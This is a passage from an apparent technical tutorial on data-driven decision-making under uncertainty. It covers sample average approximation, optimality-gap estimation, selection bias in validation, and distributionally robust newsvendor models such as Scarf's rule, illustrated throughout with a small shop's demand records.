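Using the same batch for both terms makes the bound tighter, because a batch with unfavourable outcomes raises both. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2005) gives 30 as a typical number of problems to solve. *Mixed-model Sequencing with Stochastic Failures* (2023), on scheduling car production, uses the bound as a stopping rule, enlarging the sample and solving the problem again if the bound exceeds a threshold.

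When batches are small, the estimated gap can be large even for a good decision. Suppose a simulator draws from the shop's five demands with equal probability, and the candidate is an order of 50. Its regret is zero, but with batches of five the average gap would be about 14.14 a day, all of it due to SAA's downward bias. *Leveraging Decision Diagrams to Solve Two-stage Stochastic Programs with Binary Recourse* (2022) reports a similar pattern, with a worst-case gap of 10.2 per cent with 10 simulated scenarios and 0.86 per cent with 850. Most of the improvement was in the lower bound. The upper bound on the optimal cost, which is calculated from the costs of actual decisions, fell by only 1.2 per cent, from about 37.6 to 37.15.

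Using too few batches can cause the opposite error. Some variants use a single batch to save time, and *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging* (2018) found that the bounds from these variants held in only 86.1 per cent of trials on one problem and 79.5 per cent on another. In the second problem, the candidate usually chosen had a true regret of 0.1, but it was nearly always also the best on the test batch. The estimated gap was then zero, with no spread to indicate an error.

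The shop could build a simulator by fitting a demand curve to its five records. Fresh samples from the simulator would be only as accurate as that curve, and the shop could not check the curve by drawing more of them.

### Choosing with the test data

A held-out estimate is unbiased for a decision that the test data did not help to choose. If the shop tests several methods on the same held-out days and keeps the cheapest, it is again selecting partly on luck. In the extreme case, trying every possible order on two held-out days and keeping the best is the same as SAA on two days, for which the estimated cost averaged 16.00 and the true cost averaged 57.60. With only a few methods, the bias is smaller but has the same cause.

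Simulation studies can make this mistake too. *A Stochastic Programming Approach to the Railcar Maintenance Problem* (2025) solves the SAA problem on several samples and averages the optimal values to estimate a lower bound, as Mak and colleagues' inequality allows. It then adopts the plan from the sample with the lowest optimal value, but that sample may just have contained unusually low-cost outcomes. Comparing all the plans on one larger sample would be fairer, although estimating the chosen plan's cost would then require another sample.

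Cross-validation has the same weakness. Suppose the shop considers adding a fixed buffer to whatever SAA orders, and chooses the buffer by leaving out one day at a time. The best buffer is 10 units, which lowers the estimated cost from 60 to 54. If the five demands are in fact equally likely, the buffer's true effect is quite different:

| | Without buffer | With buffer of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out estimate | 60 | 54 |
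| True average cost, four days of records | 56.13 | 54.12 |
| True average cost, five days of records | 54.54 | 55.20 |

With four records, the buffer saves 2 a day rather than 6. With five, it does slight harm because SAA's order already includes a buffer of sorts. SAA orders the third of four demands, which is exactly 75 per cent of the way up, but the fourth of five, which is 80 per cent.

The remedy is to hold out a separate test set that is not used in the selection, or to repeat the entire selection inside each round of cross-validation. Both leave less data for choosing the orders. If the shop left out one day to judge the final method and another to choose the buffer, it would have three days of data left for choosing its orders. Tuning the radius of an ambiguity set raises the same problem.

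### What theory guarantees for the newsvendor

Cross-validation and the bootstrap cannot measure regret, because that requires knowing the cost of the best decision. For the newsvendor problem, the formula of Besbes and Mouchtaki gives an upper bound on regret before anyone looks at the data. It assumes that demands are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that the shop observes all demand, including demand from customers it turned away. Demand must be non-negative with a finite mean, but its distribution can otherwise have any shape.

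The shop's worst case of 38 per cent takes only a few lines to check. Suppose nobody comes on 52 per cent of days and exactly $Q$ customers come on the others. The best order is $Q$, which wastes $Q$ units on 52 per cent of days and so costs $0.52Q$ on average. Ordering nothing costs $3 \times 0.48Q = 1.44Q$. SAA orders nothing if at least four of its five records are zero, which happens with probability

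$$5(0.52)^4(0.48) + (0.52)^5 \approx 0.21.$$

The expected regret is therefore about $0.21 \times 0.92Q$, or 38 per cent of $0.52Q$.

Relative regret is worst when demand can take only two values, because the best achievable cost can then be low, while a wrong guess makes the shop order for the opposite extreme. With heavy-tailed demand, relative regret stays moderate because even someone who knew the distribution would face high costs.

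The table shows how many records SAA needs before its worst-case regret falls below a target and stays there, with an earlier bound for comparison.

| Critical quantile | Regret below 25% | Below 10% | Below 5% | Earlier bound for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 31 | 84 | 9,921 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 41 | 116 | 14,881 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 71 | 210 | 29,762 |

More ordinary distributions need even fewer records. In Besbes and Mouchtaki's simulations at a critical quantile of 0.9, the shortfall fell to 10 per cent with 14 records for uniform demand and 20 for exponential demand. This is encouraging for a shop with a year or two of weekly sales. With 10 records, though, the worst-case shortfall at that quantile is 49.3 per cent.

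The shop's worst-case regret rises from 24 per cent with six records to 30 per cent with seven. Although the worst distribution changes with $N$, the seventh record can increase regret even when the distribution stays the same. Under the distribution that is worst for seven records, regret is 30 per cent with seven records but at most 24 per cent with six, because 24 per cent is the six-record maximum over all distributions. A shop facing that demand would do better, on average, to discard the seventh record.

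For large $N$, SAA's worst-case regret is approximately $0.17/\sqrt{q(1-q)N}$, where $q$ is the critical quantile, and no other method has a better worst case to leading order. With the shop's costs, this is about 4 per cent for 100 records. The $1/N$ rate found earlier for smooth problems is faster than this $1/\sqrt N$ rate because it applies to one fixed distribution, while here the distribution can become harder as $N$ grows.

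### Bad luck in the data as well as the outcome

These results all concern average cost. Some decision-makers care more about their worst outcomes and use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead. Two papers from 2026 show that, under CVaR, learning from a sample adds a risk that the usual analysis omits.

In a chain where each shop chooses an order from its own records, the head office can average each shop's worst tenth of days and then average the results over the shops, or it can pool the days of all the shops and average the worst tenth of the pool. The pooled figure is never lower, and it is usually higher because the shops with unlucky records contribute more than their share of bad days. The two calculations always agree for ordinary averages.

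Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, split the regret of the pooled figure accordingly. Let $Q(x)$ be the CVaR of a fixed decision $x$ and $Q^*$ the lowest attainable. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}[h(\hat x,\xi)] - Q^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[Q(\hat x)] - Q^*\big) + \big(\mathrm{CVaR}[h(\hat x,\xi)] - \mathbb{E}[Q(\hat x)]\big),$$

where the CVaR of $h(\hat x,\xi)$ covers the data and the outcome together. The first bracket is the expected regret after the sample has fixed the decision. The second is what they call the sample-risk premium.

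Their smallest example has a premium but no bad decisions. One action always costs 1. The other costs 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the worst half of outcomes, both cost 1, so both are optimal. The decision-maker takes the safe action if the first observation was a 2, and the risky one otherwise. Over data and outcomes together, the cost is 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 4/16 and 0 with probability 9/16. The worst half averages 1.25. The extra 0.25 is all premium, because either action was optimal.

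How fast the premium shrinks depends on the problem. If costs vary smoothly and have a continuous density near the cutoff for the worst outcomes, both parts normally shrink like $1/N$. In the newsvendor problem measured by profit, the regret after the sample still falls like $1/N$, but the premium falls only like $1/\sqrt N$, because profit is the same on every day when the shop sells out, and that amount changes with the order. This slower rate requires a single best order strictly inside the allowed range, and continuous, bounded demand with a positive density there. The slower rate also depends on measuring profit, because the shop's costs of 3 and 1 do not concentrate at a single value in this way if demand is continuous.

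Besbes and Rieger calculate both parts for SAA when demand is uniform between 0 and 1, the purchase price is half the selling price, and an order is judged by its average profit in the worst tenth of outcomes. By that measure, the best order earns 0.0125.

| Observations | Regret after the sample | Sample-risk premium | Premium's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.0023 | 0.0074 | 76% |
| 430 | 0.0006 | 0.0046 | 89% |
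| 1,630 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 95% |
| 6,430 | 0.00004 | 0.0013 | 97% |

The premium may not vanish as the sample grows. In *Beyond Expected Profit*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) construct a case in which demand is either 0 or 1, with the probability of zero set so that every order from 0 to 1 is equally good. However much data it has, SAA keeps switching between 0 and 1 because of small fluctuations in the sample. With a surplus cost of 1, a shortage cost of 9 and a focus on the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, its premium approaches 0.45. If demand can follow any distribution between 0 and 1, SAA's worst-case regret stays above 1 even with 10,000 observations, while always ordering 1, regardless of the data, has a worst-case regret of exactly 1.

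The problem here is that the order is unstable. Averaging several neighbouring observations instead of picking one makes it more stable. With a suitable number of neighbours, the worst-case regret falls like $N^{-1/4}$. No method can improve on that rate, which is much slower than the $N^{-1/2}$ possible for average cost.

Leave-one-out costs roughly reflect this combined risk because each comes from an order based on a different sample. In the shop's case, the two highest are 210 and 30, which average 120, whereas the costs on the two worst days for an order of 50 averaged 105.

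### When to go on to a robust method

A sensible first step is to check whether the estimated shortfall would change any decision. It might for the shop, which would refuse the supplier's flat charge of 50 at an estimate of 48 a day but accept it at an estimate of 60. If no budget or choice depends on the difference, SAA is enough.

If the shortfall matters, the next step is to check how the decision changes between rounds of cross-validation. The shop's order was always 40 or 50, and on its five records these cost 54 and 48 a day respectively. When the candidate decisions cost nearly the same, the main error is in the estimated cost, and adding a margin from the bootstrap to that estimate is simpler than changing the method.

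A robust method is worth trying in three situations:

- Leaving out a few observations leads to decisions with very different costs on the data left out.
- A simulator or a theoretical bound cannot rule out a regret that the decision-maker could not afford.
- The decision-maker cares about the worst outcomes and will apply the same rule to many data sets, and the pooled costs are much worse than promised.

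The shop meets the second condition if it could not afford a regret of 38 per cent. It would still have to compare the robust order with the SAA order on days that neither method had used for fitting or tuning. The best attainable cost is the same for both, so any difference in their out-of-sample costs is a difference in regret. But with five records, the shop could distinguish only a very large difference from noise.

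## What a set of distributions is meant to achieve

SAA can go wrong because the empirical distribution differs from the true one. Kuhn and colleagues explain in their 2019 tutorial why a better estimate of the distribution is not enough to fix this. The optimizer's curse arises even when the estimate is unbiased, and the empirical distribution already approaches the true one about as fast as any distribution confined to $N$ points can. They therefore change the optimisation problem instead of the estimate.

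### The robust problem

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the ambiguity set. The distributionally robust problem is

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,\xi)].$$

For each decision $x$, the inner maximum is the highest expected cost under any distribution in the set. The outer minimum picks the decision with the lowest such maximum, and that value is the promised cost. (If no distribution attains the maximum, a supremum replaces it.) This is like a game in which the shop places its order and an opponent, having seen it, chooses the distribution of demand from the set that makes the order most expensive.

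If the set contains only the empirical distribution, the opponent has no choice and the problem is SAA. If it contains every distribution on a range of outcomes, the opponent can put all the probability on the worst outcome. The problem is then classical robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities and minimises the highest cost over the range. If the range were 20 to 110 customers and the shop could order fractions of a unit, it would order 87.5. Its cost would be 67.5 at either end of the range and lower in between. In their 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand, and describe it as a response to the excessive caution of classical robust optimisation.

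A simplified version of the shop's problem shows what happens between the extremes. Suppose the shop knows that a busy day brings 110 customers and that any other day brings 20, 30, 40 or 50 with equal probability. It does not know the probability $p$ of a busy day. An order $x$ between 50 and 110 leaves $x-35$ units over on an average ordinary day and falls $110-x$ short on a busy one, so its expected cost is

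$$(1-p)(x-35) + 3p(110-x) = (x-35) + p\,(365-4x).$$

One of the five recorded days was busy, so the empirical distribution has $p = 20$ per cent. Let the ambiguity set contain every $p$ from 10 to 30 per cent. The expected cost is linear in $p$, so the worst case is always at 10 or 30 per cent.

| Order | Cost if p = 10% | Cost if p = 20% | Cost if p = 30% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31.5 | 48 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
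| 91.25 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 110 | 67.5 | 60 | 52.5 | 67.5 |

The robust order is 91.25, the size at which $365-4x$ is zero, so the expected cost is the same whatever $p$ is. This cost is lower than that of ordering 50 only if $p$ is above 25 per cent, which is more than the records suggest. The shop might still place the robust order for any of three reasons.

### Coverage: a promise that holds

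Suppose the shop builds its ambiguity set from the data by a method that captures the true distribution $P$ with probability at least $1-b$. Let $\hat x$ be the robust decision and $\hat J$ its promised cost. Then the out-of-sample cost of $\hat x$ is at most $\hat J$, also with probability at least $1-b$. The proof takes two lines. Whenever $P$ is in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h(\hat x,\xi)] \;\le\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_Q[h(\hat x,\xi)] \;=\; \hat J,$$

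because a maximum over the set is at least the value at any one member. And $P$ is in the set with probability at least $1-b$.

The inequality holds for all decisions at once, so, unlike with SAA, it does not matter that the same data were used to choose $\hat x$. The converse of the theorem is false, because the inequality can hold even when $P$ lies outside the set. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, discusses sets that can never contain a continuous distribution but still give valid bounds with high probability.

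In the simplified problem, the shop can use a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for $p$ as its set. If one of the five sampled days was busy, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval runs from about 0.5 to 72 per cent. The table compares this method with SAA, which here treats the observed share of busy days as the true $p$ and chooses the smallest order if several tie. Its figures cover every five-day sample the shop might have drawn.

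| | SAA | Robust, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **True p = 20%** | | |
| Reliability | 41% | 99% |
| Average promised cost | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average out-of-sample cost | 53.1 | 56.3 |
| **True p = 30%** | | |
| Reliability | 0% | over 99% |
| Average promised cost | 38.1 | 56.1 |
| Average out-of-sample cost | 60.4 | 56.1 |

The robust cost bound is reliable in both cases, as the theorem guarantees. The robust orders cost about 3 a day more than SAA's in the first case and about 4 a day less in the second, but the theorem implies neither difference.

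### A valid bound is not a lower cost

A simpler way to get a valid bound is to add a large enough constant to SAA's promised cost. In the simplified problem, adding 88 gives a bound that holds with at least 95 per cent probability, whatever $p$ is. The order and its true cost stay the same, so if reliability were the only aim, the decision would not need to change. The bias correction by Iyengar and colleagues also revises only the reported cost.

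The robust guarantee is much lower than this crude one. For the shop's actual records, SAA plus 88 comes to 136, against 56.25 for the robust order. Most of that difference comes from changing the order. If the shop orders 50, the worst case over the same confidence interval is still about 133, because nobody can rule out frequent busy days after seeing only five days. The robust order has the lowest cost that the shop can guarantee from this set, but it may not have the lowest actual cost.

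Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn would ideally minimise the out-of-sample cost, but nobody can compute that without knowing $P$. They instead pursue a "more modest but achievable goal", a low predicted cost that the true cost is unlikely to exceed. The title of the paper by Van Parys and colleagues ends with the claim that distributionally robust optimisation "is Optimal", which also refers to the predicted cost. They consider every way of turning data into a predicted cost and a decision, and keep those for which the probability of underestimating the true cost falls exponentially, at a chosen rate or faster, as data accumulate. Their theorem shows that, among these, a robust method with a particular Kullback-Leibler set gives the lowest predictions, but it does not compare the true costs of the decisions.

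Coverage does imply something about regret, however. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, warn against confusing the two quantities and then derive a link between them. Let $x^*$ be the best decision under $P$. The robust decision has the lowest worst-case cost, so $\hat J$ is at most the worst-case cost of $x^*$. If $P$ is in the set, it follows that

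$$\mathbb{E}_P[h(\hat x,\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_P[h(x^*,\xi)] \;\le\; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_Q[h(x^*,\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_P[h(x^*,\xi)].$$

The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the set inflates the cost of the truly best decision, $x^*$. The comparable argument for SAA requires bounding the estimation error of every decision SAA might choose, whereas this one involves only $x^*$. That could be an advantage when there are very many possible decisions.

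The bound is only useful if the set is small. Suppose $p$ is really 20 per cent, so that 50 is the best order and costs 48. With a set from 10 to 30 per cent, the worst-case cost of ordering 50 is 64.5, so the bound on regret is 16.5. With the confidence interval as the set, the bound is about 85. The actual regret of ordering 91.25 is 8.25 in both cases. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it does not show that the robust decision has lower regret than SAA's.

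### Regularisation: a penalty on fragile decisions

SAA tends to pick decisions that happened to suit the sample. Taking a worst case counteracts this by adding a penalty to each decision's average cost, equal to how much that cost could rise if the probabilities were somewhat different. In machine learning, adding such a penalty to discourage overfitting is called regularisation.

The penalty is easy to see in the simplified problem. Let the set contain every $p$ within $\delta$ of the observed 20 per cent. For an order $x$ between 50 and 110, the worst expected cost is

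$$(38 + 0.2x) \;+\; \delta\,|365-4x|.$$

The first part is the average cost on the records, and the second is the penalty. Each unit added to an order of 50 raises the average cost by 0.2 and lowers the penalty by $4\delta$. If $\delta$ is less than 5 percentage points, the shop still orders 50 and only the promised cost rises. If $\delta$ is larger, the order jumps to 91.25, where the penalty is zero.

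The penalty can also distinguish between decisions that SAA rates equally. If none of the five recorded days had been busy, every order from 40 to 50 would have had the same average cost, 15. Allowing for even a small probability of a busy day makes 50 the best of these orders. At $p = 20$ per cent, ordering 50 would save the shop 6 a day compared with ordering 40.

*A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) and *Worst-case sensitivity* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2020) treat this trade-off between average cost and sensitivity to errors in the distribution as the essence of distributionally robust optimisation. For sets that reweight the observations, sensitivity is roughly the spread of the costs, and for sets that move the observations, it is roughly how steeply the cost changes as they move.

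This argument concerns the decision itself, so unlike coverage it could explain a lower out-of-sample cost. But a less fragile decision is not always a cheaper one. Near the best decision $x^*$, the regret of a smooth problem is roughly proportional to the squared error $(\hat x - x^*)^2$. In a large sample, the error $e$ of the SAA decision averages close to zero, and making the problem slightly robust moves the decision by a nearly fixed amount $c$. The average squared error then becomes

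$$\mathbb{E}[(e+c)^2] \approx \mathbb{E}[e^2] + c^2,$$

which is higher than before. Lam turns this into a theorem for smooth costs and a fixed number of decision variables. As $N$ grows and the radius shrinks to zero, no ambiguity set or penalty of the usual kinds has lower expected regret than SAA, to leading order. Nor does any of them do better by a measure that weighs large regrets more heavily.

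A theorem about large samples does not rule out gains in small ones, where the penalty can also change how much the decision varies from one sample to the next. Gotoh and colleagues show that, for a quadratic objective, a little robustness helps if it makes the decision vary less and hurts if it makes it vary more. In the second case, planning for a slightly *favourable* distribution would beat SAA, as it did in an inventory problem they simulated. In both cases, the gain from the best setting shrinks like $1/N^2$. They think protection against errors in the distribution is a better reason to use a robust method than a lower average cost, which it only occasionally brings. Someone who wants the lower cost therefore needs evidence from their own problem.

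### Ambiguity: preferring known odds

A decision-maker might also choose the robust order simply because they dislike not knowing the odds. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. The standard illustration is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 green and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 green and red balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2024, *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*).

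Suppose someone prefers the first urn whether the winning colour is green or red. No single probability can explain both preferences, because together they imply that green and red each have less than an even chance in the second urn, and the two chances must add up to one. The preferences make sense if the person considers a set of probabilities. If they allow for anything between 30 and 70 green balls, the worst chance of winning from the second urn is 30 per cent for either colour, compared with 50 per cent from the first.

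Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this way of choosing a foundation in 1989. Ordinary expected utility theory rests partly on an independence axiom: if someone prefers one option to another, they should still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened this axiom and added one on hedging, by which a person who is indifferent between two options never prefers either of them to a mixture of the two. In Ellsberg's second urn, half a bet on green and half a bet on red pays half the prize for certain, so the mixture removes the ambiguity. With some further standard axioms, they proved that such a person acts as if they had a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions and chose the option $f$ that solves

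$$\max_f \; \min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[u(f)],$$

where $u$ measures how much the person values each result. This is maxmin expected utility. If utility is minus the cost, it is the robust problem with the signs reversed.

On this view, the shop can choose the robust order without expecting it to be cheaper. If $p$ is 20 per cent, ordering 91.25 costs an extra 8.25 a day, and an owner who dislikes ambiguity may think that worth paying for an expected cost that does not depend on $p$. The argument is sound for that owner but gives nobody else a reason to choose the robust order. Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence of ambiguity aversion from financial markets, insurance, brain imaging and experiments in which rhesus macaques gambled for juice. This evidence shows that the preference is common, but not that a shop should base its stock control on it.

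The theorem does not specify where the set comes from, either. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive it from a person's preferences, whereas a data-driven method builds it from observations. Bariletto and colleagues note that its size reflects both how little the person knows and how cautious they are. More data should reduce the person's ignorance, but there is no reason for it to change their caution.

### Averaging over distributions instead

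A Bayesian would also consider many distributions, but would weight them by plausibility and minimise the average cost. In the simplified problem, the expected cost is linear in $p$, so only the average value of $p$ matters. Suppose the shop's prior opinion counts as two extra days of records, one of them busy. Together with the real records, that makes two busy days in seven, or 29 per cent, and the best order is 110, more than the robust order. If the prior instead counts as ten extra days, one of them busy, the average is 13 per cent and the shop orders 50. Averaging can be more or less cautious than planning for the worst case, depending on the prior.

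The same mixing works for whole distributions. Bariletto and colleagues use a standard prior called the Dirichlet process. Under this prior, the average distribution after $N$ observations is a mixture of the empirical distribution, with weight $N/(N+\alpha)$, and a prior guess, with weight $\alpha/(N+\alpha)$. The expected loss under the prior guess acts as a penalty, so this method also regularises, without using a worst case. For least-squares prediction with a standard normal prior guess, it reproduces ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The regularisation argument therefore supports Bayesian averaging as well as robust optimisation.

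Bayesian averaging makes good use of real prior knowledge and does not let one implausible distribution settle the decision. But it needs a prior, and the cost it predicts is an average over distributions, not a bound that holds for each of them. It is also neutral towards ambiguity, so it rates two decisions with the same average cost as equally good, even if one costs the same under every plausible distribution and the other might turn out far more expensive.

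Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a compromise between averaging over the distributions and considering only the worst case, which *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) adapts to data. It applies an increasing convex function to the expected cost under each distribution before averaging, so that high expected costs count for more. One such function is $e^{t/\beta}$, where $t$ is the expected cost. Suppose the shop thinks values of 10 and 30 per cent for $p$ are equally likely and has to choose between ordering 50 and 91.25. Ordering 50 has the lower average cost, 48, but ordering 91.25 has the lower worst-case cost. With the exponential function, the choice switches from 50 to 91.25 when $\beta$ falls below about 13.5. The method approaches plain averaging as $\beta$ grows and the worst case as $\beta$ approaches zero.

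### Too much caution, and what a good set needs

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that the true demand distribution need not be the most expensive one in the set. A shop that prepares for the most expensive one may therefore pay every day for protection it does not need.

The usual reply is that the user controls the worst case by choosing the size and shape of the set. In the simplified problem, a set extending less than 5 percentage points either side of the observed share leaves the order at 50. The shape also affects the upper bound on expected cost. Classical robust optimisation gave a bound of 67.5 because it had to allow for 20 customers every day and for 110 customers every day, although the records contradict both. Keeping the known pattern of ordinary days and leaving only $p$ open lowers the bound to 56.25. The user can also allow every distribution, but subtract from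 each one's expected cost a penalty that grows with its distance from the empirical distribution.

I find no fault with this reply except that it weakens the case for coverage.

The two aims conflict, because a set small enough to avoid needless caution may be too small to contain the true distribution reliably. After five days of records, a 95 per cent interval for $p$ covers most of the possible values. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say that the radius from their coverage theorem gives over-conservative decisions in practice, partly because the resulting set is larger than coverage requires and partly because the promise can hold without coverage. They recommend setting the radius by the bootstrap or cross-validation. This may well give better decisions, but the two-line proof no longer guarantees the promise.

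Their criteria for a good ambiguity set reflect these competing demands:

- **It should be likely to contain the true distribution.** The coverage theorem depends on this.
- **It should be small.** Otherwise it admits far-fetched distributions, which make the decision too cautious and the bound on regret too loose. It should also shrink as data accumulate, so that the decision approaches the true optimum.
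- **The user should be able to construct it from the data.** In the simplified problem this took one observed share and an interval around it. A real shop does not know the pattern of its ordinary days and has to allow for errors in the whole distribution.
- **The resulting problem should be solvable.** The inner maximum usually runs over infinitely many distributions. The shop had to check only the two ends of an interval, but in general the user needs a set for which the worst case reduces to a problem that standard software can handle.

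## Sets defined by moments and by statistical tests

A few summary figures are enough to build a set that a user can construct and often solve. The user fixes or bounds some averages of the outcome, such as its mean and variance, and states the range of values it can take, known as its support. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution that agrees with these figures. Statisticians call such averages moments, so this is a moment set. Kuhn and colleagues write it as

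$$\mathcal{P} = \{Q \text{ on } \Xi : \mathbb{E}_Q[f(\xi)] \in \mathcal{F}\},$$

where $\Xi$ is the support, $f$ lists the quantities to average and $\mathcal{F}$ contains the permitted averages. If $f(\xi) = (\xi, \xi^2)$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is a single point, the set fixes the mean and the variance.

### Scarf's rule

Scarf's newsvendor of 1958 knows the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand and nothing else. Let $b$ be the cost of each unit short and $h$ the cost of each unit left over. An order $x$ then costs

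$$h(x-\xi) + (b+h)\max(\xi-x,\,0).$$

The first term has the same expectation under every distribution with mean $\mu$, so the worst case depends only on the expected shortage. For any number $u$, $\max(u,0) = \tfrac12(|u|+u)$. The average of $|\xi-x|$ is at most the square root of the average of $(\xi-x)^2$, which is $\sqrt{\sigma^2+d^2}$ with $d = x-\mu$. The expected cost is therefore at most

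$$hd + \tfrac12(b+h)\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2+d^2} - d\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives Scarf's order and its worst-case cost:

$$x = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{b}{h}} - \sqrt{\frac{h}{b}}\right), \qquad \text{cost} = \sigma\sqrt{bh}.$$

The shop's five demands have a mean of 50 and, dividing by $N$, a standard deviation of 31.6. With $b=3$ and $h=1$, Scarf's order is 68.3 and its worst-case cost is 54.8 a day, compared with 63.2 for SAA's order of 50 over the same set. On the five recorded days, Scarf's order would have cost 51.7 a day on average, compared with 48 for SAA's. Dividing by $N-1$ instead raises Scarf's order to 70.4 and its worst-case cost to 61.2.

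The bound is exact if $|\xi-x|$ is constant, which requires demand to take only two values, equally far from the order. For the shop, these are 31.7 on three-quarters of days and 104.8 on the rest, which gives the right mean and standard deviation. The shop has 36.5 units left over on the quiet days and falls 36.5 short on the busy ones. A shortage costs three times as much but happens a third as often, so both kinds of day contribute 27.4 to the average cost.

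Gallego and Moon (1993), in *The distribution free newsboy problem*, gave a short proof of the rule and extended it to a second purchasing opportunity, a fixed charge per order and several products. Scarf maximised profit instead of minimising cost. According to *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018), both objectives give the same order quantity when the set specifies the mean.

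Unlike SAA's order, Scarf's depends on the sizes of the demands, so one extreme record can change it greatly. If the busiest day had brought 1,000 customers instead of 110, Scarf's order would be 451.

A common objection is that the two-point distribution is unrealistic. The shop has never sold exactly 31.7 or 104.8 units, and its records show that other demands are possible. *Distributionally robust optimization with polynomial densities* (2018) gives this as a reason why many people find such models too pessimistic. Some researchers therefore allow only distributions that are, for example, symmetric or single-peaked.

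An odd worst case need not mean an odd order, however. Scarf's order is also the best order, for every $b$ and $h$, if demand has the smooth distribution function

$$F(\xi) = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\xi-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+(\xi-\mu)^2}}\right).$$

Under this distribution, demand is more than $3\sigma$ above $\mu$ on 2.6 per cent of days, compared with 0.13 per cent for a normal distribution. The heavy-tailed distribution has infinite variance, so it is not in Scarf's set, but someone who follows the rule orders as if demand had heavy tails. That is too cautious for some products and reasonable for others.

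### Mean absolute deviation

The mean absolute deviation, $\delta$, is the average distance from the mean, and it gives extreme values less weight than the standard deviation does. For the shop it is 24. Suppose the shop knows $\mu$, $\delta$ and the lowest and highest possible demands, $\ell$ and $u$. If the cost is convex in the outcome, as it is here, the same distribution is the worst case for every order. It puts probability $\delta/(2(\mu-\ell))$ on $\ell$, probability $\delta/(2(u-\mu))$ on $u$, and the rest on $\mu$. Kuhn and colleagues trace this result to Ben-Tal and Hochman in 1972.

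If demand lies between 20 and 110, the shop should plan for 20 customers on 40 per cent of days, 50 on 40 per cent and 110 on 20 per cent. The smallest order that covers 75 per cent of days is 50, at a cost of 48. SAA gives the same order and predicted cost. The set adds no protection because an order equal to the mean costs $(b+h)\delta/2$ under every distribution in it.

*Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) shows that the worst-case cost is made up of straight lines that meet the true cost at the lowest demand, the mean and the highest demand. The best order is one of these three values. If a shortage cost the shop 5 instead of 3, the order would jump from 50 to 110, whereas Scarf's would rise from 68.3 to 78.3. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) gives a formula for a threshold on the highest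 possible demand, above which a pessimistic newsvendor no longer orders more than the mean. The shop's threshold is 98, which is below the demand of 110 it has already seen.

These corners make larger problems easy to solve. With several products and a shared budget, the 2023 paper finds the orders by linear programming. In *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025), only three values need checking for each of a retailer's two order quantities. The approach is less convenient if the cost depends jointly on many independent outcomes, because the worst-case distribution has $3^d$ points for $d$ outcomes, or about 3.5 billion for 20.

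### Allowing for errors in the moments

Scarf's guarantee assumes that the moments are correct, but the shop estimated them from five days. Suppose again that the five recorded demands are equally likely. About a third of five-day samples then contain no busy day. For those samples, Scarf's rule gives an upper bound of 25.5 on the expected daily cost, but the true expected cost is at least 48 whatever the shop orders.

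Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, put a margin around the estimates. Let $\hat\mu$ be the sample mean and $\hat\Sigma$ the sample covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each outcome and the covariance of each pair. Their set contains every distribution on the support that satisfies

$$(\mathbb{E}_Q[\xi]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_Q[\xi]-\hat\mu) \le \gamma_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[(\xi-\hat\mu)(\xi-\hat\mu)^\top] \preceq \gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

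With a single outcome, the first condition keeps the mean within $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ sample standard deviations of its estimate. The second keeps the average squared distance from $\hat\mu$ below $\gamma_2$ times the sample variance. (The symbol $\preceq$ means that this holds for every weighted sum of the outcomes.)

Delage and Ye calculate $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ from $N$, the desired confidence and a bound on the size of the outcomes, so that the set contains the true distribution with at least that confidence. As $N$ grows, $\gamma_1$ falls to 0 and $\gamma_2$ to 1. Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Robust Sample Average Approximation*, use the bootstrap to obtain much smaller values, chosen so that a set built from a resample would contain the records' distribution often enough.

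For a newsvendor with one product and no limits on demand, the robust order is Scarf's with $\sigma$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\gamma_2}$. $\gamma_1$ does not affect the order, because the worst-case distribution for this order has the estimated mean.

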